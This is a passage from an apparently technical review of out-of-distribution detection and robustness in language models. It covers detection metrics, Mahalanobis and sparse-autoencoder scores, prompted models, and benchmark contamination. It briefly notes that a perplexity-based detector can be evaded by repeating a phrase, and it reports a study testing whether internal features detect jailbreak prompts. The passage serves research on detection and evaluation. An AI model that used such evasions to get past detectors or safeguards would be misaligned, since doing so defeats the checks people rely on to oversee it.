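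- 20 Newsgroups, which contains discussion posts about computer hardware, motorcycles, space and other topics;
- Multi30K, a set of picture captions;
- WMT16, the English half of an English-German translation dataset;
- RTE and SNLI, two entailment datasets, with each premise and hypothesis joined into one text.

### FAR95 and AUROC on a toy example

FAR95 is the share of ID examples that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD examples. Lower is better. A detector with random scores gets a FAR95 of 95%, because it has to flag 95% of all examples to catch 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD example gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID example. Higher is better, and chance is 50%.

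Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, each read four film reviews and twenty unrelated texts, with these confidences:

| Classifier | Four film reviews | Twenty unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 | fifteen at 0.60, four at 0.80, one at 0.97 |
| B | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 | eighteen at 0.60, two at 0.97 |

Catching 95% of the unrelated texts means flagging at least 19 of them. With classifier A, the system does this by flagging everything at 0.80 or below. That also flags one of the four reviews, so FAR95 is 25%. With classifier B, a cut-off of 0.60 catches only 18, so the system has to raise it to 0.97. That also flags three of the four reviews, so FAR95 is 75%.

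AUROC compares each of the 4 reviews with each of the 20 unrelated texts, which makes 80 pairs. A's confidence is lower on the unrelated text in 20 + 19 + 19 + 15 = 73 pairs, counting the reviews in order, so its AUROC is 91.3%. B's confidence is lower in 20 + 18 + 18 + 18 = 74 pairs, so its AUROC is 92.5%.

B therefore has a better AUROC but a much worse FAR95. AUROC counts every pair equally, while FAR95 depends on the few OOD texts the classifier is most confident about. If there is one such text out of twenty, FAR95 is unaffected, but two are enough to make it much worse.

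Some later papers use a similar-looking measure, FPR95, which sets the threshold on the ID examples instead. The threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD examples it also accepts. In the toy example, the system has to accept all four reviews, so it also accepts five unrelated texts with A (25%) and two with B (10%). B now does better, so FAR95 and FPR95 figures from different papers aren't comparable.

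### The study's detection results

Each cell below gives FAR95 first and AUROC second, in percent.

| Model | 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | RTE | SNLI | WMT16 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 100 / 17 | 61 / 77 | 100 / 63 | 81 / 56 | 100 / 58 | 88.4 / 54.2 |
| word2vec average | 100 / 19 | 57 / 75 | 100 / 47 | 83 / 58 | 91 / 60 | 86.2 / 51.8 |
| word2vec LSTM | 94 / 44 | 92 / 55 | 93 / 36 | 92 / 53 | 90 / 58 | 92.2 / 49.3 |
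| word2vec ConvNet | 61 / 74 | 65 / 71 | 75 / 61 | 63 / 72 | 70 / 69 | 66.9 / 69.5 |
| GloVe average | 100 / 30 | 52 / 80 | 84 / 72 | 72 / 71 | 77 / 69 | 76.9 / 64.5 |
| GloVe LSTM | 90 / 59 | 85 / 62 | 88 / 54 | 82 / 64 | 82 / 63 | 85.4 / 60.4 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 71 / 64 | 63 / 73 | 56 / 77 | 63 / 74 | 63 / 74 | 63.1 / 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 39 / 82 | 37 / 86 | 43 / 83 | 38 / 86 | 56 / 80 | 42.5 / 83.1 |
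| BERT Base | 35 / 83 | 22 / 93 | 32 / 89 | 28 / 92 | 48 / 85 | 33.0 / 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 29 / 87 | 23 / 91 | 29 / 89 | 28 / 90 | 44 / 85 | 30.5 / 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 22 / 90 | 61 / 89 | 36 / 90 | 29 / 92 | 65 / 83 | 43.0 / 88.7 |

Every transformer has a higher AUROC than every earlier model on every source. This is a clearer advantage than any in the generalization tests. In image recognition, more accurate classifiers had not reliably been better detectors, so the result was not guaranteed.

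RoBERTa is an exception on FAR95, although it has the best mean AUROC. On Multi30K, its FAR95 is no better than that of bag-of-words and worse than that of both averaging models, and on WMT16 the GloVe ConvNet does slightly better. The paper's caption calls pretrained transformers "consistently best", which is wrong for RoBERTa on this measure. RoBERTa resembles classifier B in the toy example. It is unsure about most Multi30K captions, but roughly 5% of them get more confidence than 61% of the film reviews do.

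*Trust The Typical* (2026) reports a starker case of the same disagreement. A detector that measured a text's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data had an AUROC of about 80 to 84% on toxic text, but its false positive rate was typically above 80%.

The results on size, distillation and data only partly match the study's generalization findings. BERT Large is barely better than BERT Base. DistilBERT is clearly worse, by 9.5 points of FAR95 and 5.0 of AUROC. RoBERTa's more varied pretraining data brought no consistent benefit: its AUROC was 0.3 points better than BERT Large's, but its FAR95 was 12.5 points worse. Even BERT Large would reject about three in ten genuine film reviews to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, which is too many for most uses.

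### Were earlier models really worse than chance?

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes many of the earlier models as "frequently worse than chance". Of the 35 pairings of seven earlier models with five sources, six are worse than chance on FAR95 (above 95%) and six on AUROC (below 50%). Four pairings are worse on both measures, so eight are worse on at least one.

All eight failures involve bag-of-words, the averaging models or the word2vec LSTM, and seven involve newsgroup posts or RTE. The ConvNets always do clearly better than chance. The description in the paper's introduction, "near or worse than random chance", is more accurate and fits the word2vec LSTM on all five sources.

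A score below chance means a model is usually more confident about the unrelated text than about a film review. Length may be part of the reason. If a bag-of-words classifier adds up a weight for every word, a long post can reach an extreme total without expressing any opinion. Bag-of-words does best on Multi30K, whose captions are short like the sentences in SST-2. But the averaging models, whose averages don't grow with length, do almost as badly on newsgroup posts.

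### The same models on another task

All of these numbers come from classifiers trained on one dataset, and the earlier models look much better on another task, recognising what a user wants from a virtual assistant. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used three collections of requests to such assistants. CLINC150, the collection with the most labels, has 150 kinds of request, or intents, and 1,000 test requests that belong to none of them.

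With confidence as the score, the AUROC of bag-of-words was 91.5% on CLINC150, 94.2% on ROSTD and 92.4% on SNIPS, while RoBERTa's was 97.1%, 99.3% and 95.3%. RoBERTa was still better, but none of the earlier models came close to chance, even though the unfamiliar requests are far more similar to the familiar ones than a newsgroup post is to a film review.

Bag-of-words did even better on ROSTD (98.0%) when the researchers merged its 12 labels into 3, so having more labels doesn't seem to be the explanation. The kind of label may matter. An intent depends on topic words such as "transfer" or "vacation", which an unrelated request will often lack. Words like "good" and "terrible" turn up in all kinds of text, so almost any input can appear to contain evidence of sentiment. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the results do show that the 2020 study's near-chance scores are partly due to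 its use of SST-2.

### Background shift and semantic shift

The five OOD sources also differ from film reviews in nearly every way, including subject, style, length and task. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, object that users usually know what a system is for, so they rarely send it text meant for a different task. This objection is fair for a tool with one clear purpose, but less fair for any system open to the public.

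They divide the more realistic cases into two types. A background shift changes features that don't affect the label, as when a film-review classifier receives book reviews. A semantic shift changes the features that determine the label, typically because the input belongs to a class the classifier has never seen, such as a request for a meal voucher sent to a flight-booking system.

Confidence should be nearly blind to background shift. Let s stand for a text's semantic features and b for its background features, and assume that the two are independent and that b doesn't depend on the label. Then

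p(y | s, b) ∝ p(s | y) · p(b) · p(y).

The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore stays the same however strange the background is.

The alternative is to estimate how probable the text itself is. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the training texts without their labels and used its perplexity as the anomaly score. They compared this with the confidence of a RoBERTa Base classifier. The table gives AUROC for some of their pairs.

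| Trained on → tested on | Kind of shift | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | Background | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| SNLI → MNLI | Background | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| Five news topics → 36 others | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Four Wikipedia categories → ten others | Semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| MNLI → HANS | Challenge set | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| MNLI → padded premises | Challenge set | 51.6 | 19.6 |
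| MNLI → antonyms | Challenge set | 55.3 | 4.5 |

As the theory predicts, perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts and confidence was better on both semantic shifts, though two semantic shifts are a small sample.

The SST-2 classifier had good reason to be confident on IMDb and Yelp reviews. It got 92.0% of the IMDb reviews and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews right, about the same as on SST-2 itself (93.8%), so the low detection scores on these two datasets are not really failures. A system that rejected the reviews as unfamiliar would throw away correct answers.

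HANS is a worse problem because its examples exploit a shortcut that the classifier learned from MNLI. The classifier can be confidently wrong on them, so its confidence gives almost no warning. Perplexity detects HANS because the sentences come from a few odd templates, but it fails badly on repetitive text. The padded premises repeat "and true is true" five times, and the two sentences in each antonym example are nearly identical. GPT-2 predicts repetition easily, so it gave these examples lower perplexity than real ones. Anyone who knew that a system used this detector could get past it by repeating a phrase.

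### From confidence to distance

A classifier reduces what it has computed about a text to a few probabilities. The vector just before the output layer holds much more of that information, and many later detectors measure how far this vector lies from the vectors of the training texts.

Ordinary distance is a poor choice, because the vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let h(x) be the vector for text x, μ_c the average vector of the training texts in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the training vectors spread around their class averages. The score is

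d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. A text two units from the nearest class average along the first dimension scores 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. A text two units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16. The ordinary distance is the same in both cases, but only the second text is in a region where training texts almost never fall.

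Podolskiy and colleagues compared this score with confidence on the assistant requests, after training each model on the intents. The figures are AUROC.

| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, confidence | 94.1 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| ConvNet, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 98.1 | 87.1 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 97.1 | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 99.8 | 97.6 |

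Distance improved RoBERTa's results on all three datasets and made the ConvNet worse on SNIPS, although the SNIPS results vary a lot depending on which intents are held out. On CLINC150, it cut RoBERTa's false alarm rate from 11.6% to 6.8% at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar requests.

In their explanation, fine-tuning packs the requests for each intent into a tight cluster, and RoBERTa's cluster centres lie at right angles to one another. The training data therefore vary mainly along about as many directions as there are intents. The variance in the other directions is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies any deviation. The ConvNet's clusters are less clearly separated, with an average cosine similarity between centres of 0.35 on CLINC150, compared with 0 for RoBERTa.

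The remaining errors were mostly cases that might confuse a person. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one out. Some errors were in the dataset, which labels a plain request for today's weather forecast as unfamiliar even though weather is one of the intents.

Podolskiy and colleagues also found that distillation made detection worse when inputs were scored by confidence, but not when they were scored by Mahalanobis distance. DistilBERT's weaker results in 2020 may therefore come partly from the choice of score. A distilled model might still contain the information needed to recognise unfamiliar text, even if its output probabilities no longer reflect it.

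### Detection without labels

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, removed the need for class labels. They computed one average and one covariance matrix for all the training texts at each of a transformer's 12 layers, which gives every text 12 Mahalanobis distances, M₁ to M₁₂. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around a single group of examples, then chose weights w and a limit R so that most training texts satisfy

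w₁M₁(x) + … + w₁₂M₁₂(x) ≤ R².

They used every layer because no single layer was best in every test. With BERT's vector for its start-of-text marker, the top layer was best at distinguishing film reviews from other text, and a middle layer was best on CLINC150.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on the 2020 set-up, leaving out WMT16. RoBERTa scored an AUROC of 99.8% without having seen any sentiment labels, while the 2020 study's RoBERTa averaged about 90% on the same four sources using the model's confidence in its predictions. A test that had seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement was almost solved within a year, mostly by using the network's internal vectors instead of its output.

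A baseline in the same experiment casts further doubt on the older models' poor results. It applied the same kind of boundary to weighted word counts, compressed to 100 numbers, and reached 78.0%, whereas bag-of-words with the confidence score had averaged about 53% on these four sources. Word counts evidently contain a fair amount of information about whether a text is a film review, but a sentiment classifier's confidence is a poor way to extract it. The transformers' lead in 2020 was real, but it came partly from confidence working better as a score for them than for the older models.

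CLINC150 was much harder. RoBERTa reached 78.6% without labels, or 84.4% after two rounds of extra training on unlabelled text. With Euclidean distance instead of Mahalanobis distance, it reached only 56.9%. Podolskiy and colleagues reported 98.4% after fine-tuning on the 150 intents, which shows how much this training helps when the unfamiliar requests are close to the familiar ones.

### Is fine-tuning needed at all?

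Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa Base with a frozen one, whose pretrained weights they left unchanged. The table gives AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, with FPR95 in brackets. FPR95 here is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts.

| Familiar → unfamiliar text | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 100.0 (0.0) | 94.5 (28.5) |
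| 20 Newsgroups → IMDb | 99.0 (1.2) | 96.1 (20.6) |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 99.6 (0.4) | 89.3 (61.8) |
| Some news topics → other news topics | 55.0 (93.9) | 87.7 (46.7) |

The frozen model detected unfamiliar text almost perfectly when the text came from a different source, but did barely better than chance when it came from the same source and belonged to new classes. Using a nearest-neighbour score raised the frozen model's AUROC on the news topics to 81.6%, and fine-tuning raised it further to 92.5%.

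This happens because a pretrained RoBERTa places the vectors of all texts from one source in one compact group, far from those of other sources, and fine-tuning breaks that group into one cluster per class. A text from another source, which would have been far from the original group, can then fall in the gaps between clusters. But these clusters are also what separate a new topic from the familiar ones when both come from the same news site.

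The benefit of the frozen model also fades gradually during fine-tuning. With one training method, AUROC for distinguishing newsgroup posts from RTE fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten. This resembles the decline in effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues saw in image models. Linear probing avoids changing the pretrained part of the model, but it reached only 61% classification accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. A developer could instead keep a frozen copy of the model to detect unfamiliar sources and a fine-tuned copy to classify, but would have to run both.

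Whether such a detector is useful depends on its purpose. The frozen model flags nearly every SST-2 sentence as different from IMDb, but in experiments by Arora and colleagues, a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDb classified 89.2% of SST-2 sentences correctly. A detector can be almost perfect at telling two sources apart and still be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. AUROC on pairs of datasets measures only how well the detector separates the sources, but for reviews that the classifier can handle, identifying wrong answers is more useful.

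### Larger frozen models

The gap between easy and hard cases is smaller for larger models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) reports that large language models of every size tested, without fine-tuning, almost perfectly detected text that was very different from the in-distribution text. When the two were similar, only the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, performed satisfactorily, and fine-tuning helped considerably.

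In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil asked whether the choice of detector still matters as frozen models grow. They compared two detectors that use no labels. One measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new text's vector z to a single average of all the training vectors. The other, ReSCOPED, is based on how the density of training vectors changes around z.

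ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the training vectors. This provides an estimate of s(z), the gradient of the log density, which points towards more typical vectors. The detector then computes

T(z) = |s(z)|² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)) measures how sharply the density curves.

If the training vectors followed a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) would be −z and κ(z) would be d, so T(z) would be |z|²/d. In high dimensions, nearly all vectors drawn from that distribution have a length close to √d, so T ≈ 1. A vector very near the centre would have T close to 0, and ReSCOPED would flag it as unusual, whereas Mahalanobis distance rates vectors as more normal the closer they are to the centre. Real vectors don't follow this distribution, so ReSCOPED learns the usual range of T from the training data.

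The language results are AUROC scores for BERT and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the two benchmarks that Xu and colleagues had used.

| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

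On CLINC150, detection improves steadily with model size, and the two detectors are already level at 0.6 billion parameters. On the film reviews, the gap between them shrinks from 17.5 points to 0.2 as size increases, because ReSCOPED improves while Mahalanobis distance gains little. Even with the largest Qwen3, Mahalanobis distance does slightly worse on the reviews than it does with the much older and smaller BERT.

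For text, only two detectors and one benchmark support the claim that detector choice matters less in larger models. The evidence from images is better. Across three increasing sizes of DINOv3, an image model, the average gap between the detectors fell from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5, with ImageNet photographs as familiar data and two difficult sets of OOD photographs. Both detectors also improved, to about 88%.

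Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen models can rival or beat detectors that use labels and fine-tuning. That holds against the baselines in their language table, BERT models from the 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, but not against every older method. The RoBERTa that Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned on CLINC150's intents reached 98.4% in 2021, about 8 points above the frozen 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. But the frozen approach needs no labels or second copy of the model. ReSCOPED also adds only about 5 milliseconds to each request and can reject it before the model starts writing an answer.

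The 2020 study found that a larger model was almost no better at detection, but it compared only two sizes of BERT on texts very unlike film reviews. The later results suggest that size helps most when the unfamiliar text is similar to the training data.

### Counting the features that an input activates

Distance treats a network's internal vector as a point in space. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, published in June 2026, break the vector down into parts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a vector x from a long list of learned features, only a few of which should be active at once:

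z = ReLU(Wx + b), with Dz as the reconstruction of x.

Each number in z gives the strength of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises |x − Dz|² + λ Σ zᵢ, which rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. On text like the training data, a few features should be enough. Unfamiliar text should need more features, or produce a worse reconstruction, or both. The team combines the two signs in an "energy score":

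F(x) = |x − Dz|²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, since log 1 = 0. One that is active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength, so rare features get the most weight.

Large language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find any that is certainly new to them. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, and added typos to the test stories. When every word had a typo, the number of active features in a middle layer rose by nearly 30%. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for separating clean stories from altered ones.

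| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 81.5 | 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2 | 98.2 |
| Entropy | 57.3 | 78.4 |

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, much like the 2020 confidence score, and it again does worst. The energy score does modestly better than Mahalanobis distance. The energy score also varies with style, and its average rose as expected from 528 for the training stories to 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare.

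In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, typos also activated more features, and typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy on MMLU questions from 66.7% to 51.0%. But the energy scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's pretraining data contained many typos. The clearest results therefore come from a toy model and an artificial shift.

The team also applied the idea to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Successful jailbreaks activated more features in Llama than unsuccessful ones, but this difference was only weakly useful for detection. A classifier based on the number of extra features labeled about 68% of prompts correctly, compared with about 54% for always guessing "unsuccessful".

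Finally, Suresh and colleagues tried to correct a shift as well as detect it. They trained Llama so that its features on error-filled speech transcripts matched its features on the clean versions of the same passages. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean text. The gap between the two shrank by only about one point, so most of the gain seems to come from the model getting better at the task in general.

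## Prompted large language models and what counts as out-of-distribution

A developer who wants a sentiment classifier no longer has to fine-tune one. She can give a large language model a review and ask whether it is positive or negative, which is called zero-shot prompting. She can also include a few labeled examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Neither method changes the model's weights.

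Hendrycks and colleagues defined ID and OOD by the source of the task's training data, but a zero-shot model has no such data. If it scores 95% on SST-2 and 90% on IMDb, IMDb may simply be harder for it. Choosing SST-2 as the ID dataset would be arbitrary, and choosing IMDb instead would change the generalization gap from 5 points to −5.

With in-context learning, the source of the prompt's examples can partly substitute for the fine-tuning distribution. But a handful of examples can teach a model far less than the 67,000 that SST-2 provides for fine-tuning, and most of what the model knows about reviews comes from pretraining. Another option is to treat the pretraining data as the training data. Very little ordinary text would then be clearly OOD for a model trained on much of the public web, and outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models to check.

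### Fine-tuned and prompted models on the same tests

Awadalla and colleagues used SQuAD as the reference for every model in their question-answering testbed, including those that had never trained on it. The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Zero-shot and in-context models did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best fine-tuned model on SQuAD did about as well on the other datasets as the best in-context model, and beat it by more than 10 points on SQuAD itself.

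Part of this result may come from using SQuAD as the reference. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model some things that help only on SQuAD, such as how much of a sentence its annotators usually marked as the answer. A zero-shot model hasn't learned these things, which can lower its SQuAD score. It can then appear above the trend, with high effective robustness, without being any better at unfamiliar questions.

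A growing advantage on in-distribution data would also explain why the GPT models lost effective robustness as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Models fine-tuned to write out their answers after a prompt kept more of their robustness than models fine-tuned with a new output layer to mark the answer in the text. This fits the theory that a randomly initialised output layer distorts pretrained features.

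The prompted and fine-tuned models in that testbed often differed in size and design. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) removed this difference by applying both methods to the same OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples. The ID dataset was RTE and the OOD test was HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts. A 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 16 examples did about as well as a 30-billion-parameter model using in-context learning, and fine-tuning improved further with larger models and more examples. This experiment compared raw OOD accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the result on effective robustness, but it weakens the practical case for prompting.

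The first version of *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, from June 2023, compares models on the BOSS benchmark. The table below gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for question answering. The in-context examples came from the in-distribution dataset, Amazon for sentiment and SQuAD for question answering. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

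| Model and method | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | SQuAD (ID) | AdvQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 74.1 | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| T5-3B, zero-shot | 84.6 | 33.6 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 13.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, in-context | 84.3 | 55.2 | 42.7 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 37.4 | 44.2 | 43.8 |
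| text-davinci-003, in-context | 84.6 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, in-context | 87.8 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 75.1 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that small fine-tuned models are best on ID data and that large prompted models are better on most OOD data. The sentiment results support this. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, trails T5-large by 6 points on Amazon but leads it by 27.5 on DynaSent and 19 on SemEval. The question-answering results are mixed. Text-davinci-003 leads by 32 points on SearchQA, but the fine-tuned T5-3B equals it on AdvQA and beats it by almost 12 points on NewsQA.

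Prompting itself doesn't seem to explain the OpenAI models' success. T5-3B did better with fine-tuning than with prompting on all eight datasets. LLaMA-7B with in-context learning also did worse than the much smaller T5-large on four of the six OOD sets. OpenAI's models differed from these in size, pretraining data and later training, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

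Yuan and colleagues also tried in-context examples from the OOD dataset's own training data. A prompted model's target drop can then be calculated as its score with these matching examples minus its score with examples from the ID dataset. On the three sentiment sets, this drop is between −3.7 and 0.9 points for text-davinci-003 and between −0.1 and 1.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The matching examples therefore barely helped, and sometimes lowered the score. They helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more on question answering (3.5 points on AdvQA and 6.3 on NewsQA), perhaps because they show how long an answer should be.

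The target drop is therefore still well defined for in-context learning, but it measures how sensitive the model is to the choice of examples in the prompt. It can be close to zero whether the model has never seen text like the test data or has seen the test data itself.

### Has the model already seen the test?

That second possibility is the main reason to distrust OOD scores for large language models. The argument goes like this:

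1. The pretraining data are so large that they may contain a public test set, or a lot of text that closely resembles it.
2. A model that has seen the questions or their close equivalents can score well by recalling the answers.
3. A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence that the model generalizes to unfamiliar text.

Yuan and colleagues raised this objection to their own comparison, since nobody outside OpenAI could tell which BOSS datasets were OOD for its models. The objection doesn't show that any particular score is inflated, and how much it matters depends on how common overlap between training and test data is and how much it raises scores.

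In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data for Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks, because the exercises include tasks as common as flattening a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain solutions to those. It is more worrying that none of the methods they tested for removing test questions from training data, which are the ones developers use, caught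 more than 6.5% of the duplicates on its own.

To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of the benchmark, even though the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the second half. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed MuSR accuracy. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR questions without becoming better at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

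A much smaller share of duplicates in the training data also raised accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of benchmark questions. When they included duplicates at that rate, accuracy on the unseen half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. However, they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data and used synthetic ones in this experiment. The result shows how much contamination could inflate a score, but not how much it has inflated published scores.

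The experiment also shows that "recall" is too narrow a word, because accuracy rose even on the unseen half, where the model had no answers to recall. In the terms of the 2020 study, the duplicates had turned MuSR into an in-distribution test.

If overlap comes in degrees, the definition of OOD could too. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) treats a statement as more OOD the higher its perplexity, and checks this measure against the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series. For a text with m short word sequences g₁, …, g_m, where c(gᵢ) is the number of times gᵢ occurs in the pretraining data, the score is

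log[(1/m) Σ c(gᵢ)].

A low score means that the text's phrases are rare in the training data. This defines "unfamiliar" for a model with no task training set, without requiring a line between ID and OOD. However, computing the score requires access to the pretraining data, and it would miss most semantic duplicates, which share ideas with the test question but not phrases. A question could therefore get a low score even though the model had trained on several close equivalents.

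### Tests on text newer than the training data

A model can't have memorised a test that didn't exist when its developers collected the training data. Yuan and colleagues therefore considered a shift in time the only confirmed distribution shift for large language models. Testing on new text rules out word-for-word copies of the questions in the training data, but the data may still contain older equivalents, and such tests introduce other problems.

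A model's training cutoff can be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that it often differs a lot from the release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. New tests also age quickly and tend to be small. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles written by people, includes 254 posted since May 2026. These are newer than the stated training data of six of the nine models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, but not that of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Grok 4.7. Only 56 of the 254 are in the evaluation set, so an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, and only a large drop would be noticeable.

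The paper also concedes that a lower score on the new puzzles could mean that puzzles have become harder. Scores on ReCoRD's Daily Mail questions are ambiguous in the same way.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found a way round this for small models. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on web text from each year, then tested each model on every year. If L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s, the excess error is

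ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Both terms use the same test text, so its difficulty cancels out, as it does in the target drop. Excess error grew steadily with the gap between the two years. It was larger for models trained on older text and tested on newer text, as every deployed model is, than for the reverse. Time is therefore a distribution shift for language models, although some of the shift comes from changes in how web crawlers collect text rather than in what people write.

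Researchers can't retrain a commercial model for every year, so they have only its raw scores. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Accuracy fell over the years on SCIDOCA, where a model predicts citations in scientific papers, and rose on StreamingQA, which asks about news articles. The StreamingQA articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6's training data ends, so the rise can't be due to articles being newer than that data. Scores evidently change over time for other reasons, which might also explain a drop after the training cutoff.

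Whether accuracy falls after the cutoff also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) compares two kinds of question based on the same scientific papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the papers' text, accuracy usually fell for papers published after the cutoff. Accuracy did not fall when a language model had turned the papers into multi-step problems, and this held for several families of leading models.

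Models probably do better on the fill-in questions if they were trained on the paper, so contamination would produce the drop. The rewritten problems may show no drop because they test reasoning, which doesn't depend on having seen any particular text. *Test of Time* offers another explanation, that rewriting makes the source unrecognisable, so models don't benefit from it even when it was in their training data. In either case, similar performance before and after the cutoff date doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of contamination.

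*HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can tell real citations from invented ones. Four models from several companies, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real citations as invented more often when the papers were from 2024 and 2025, with error rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher than for older papers. The models seem to have taken a paper's absence from their training data as a sign that it didn't exist. More recent training data don't fully explain which models avoided this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly while another Google model with a comparable cutoff did better. All of these models have since been superseded. The comparison is also imprecise, because early 2024 papers were new only to the models with the oldest training data.

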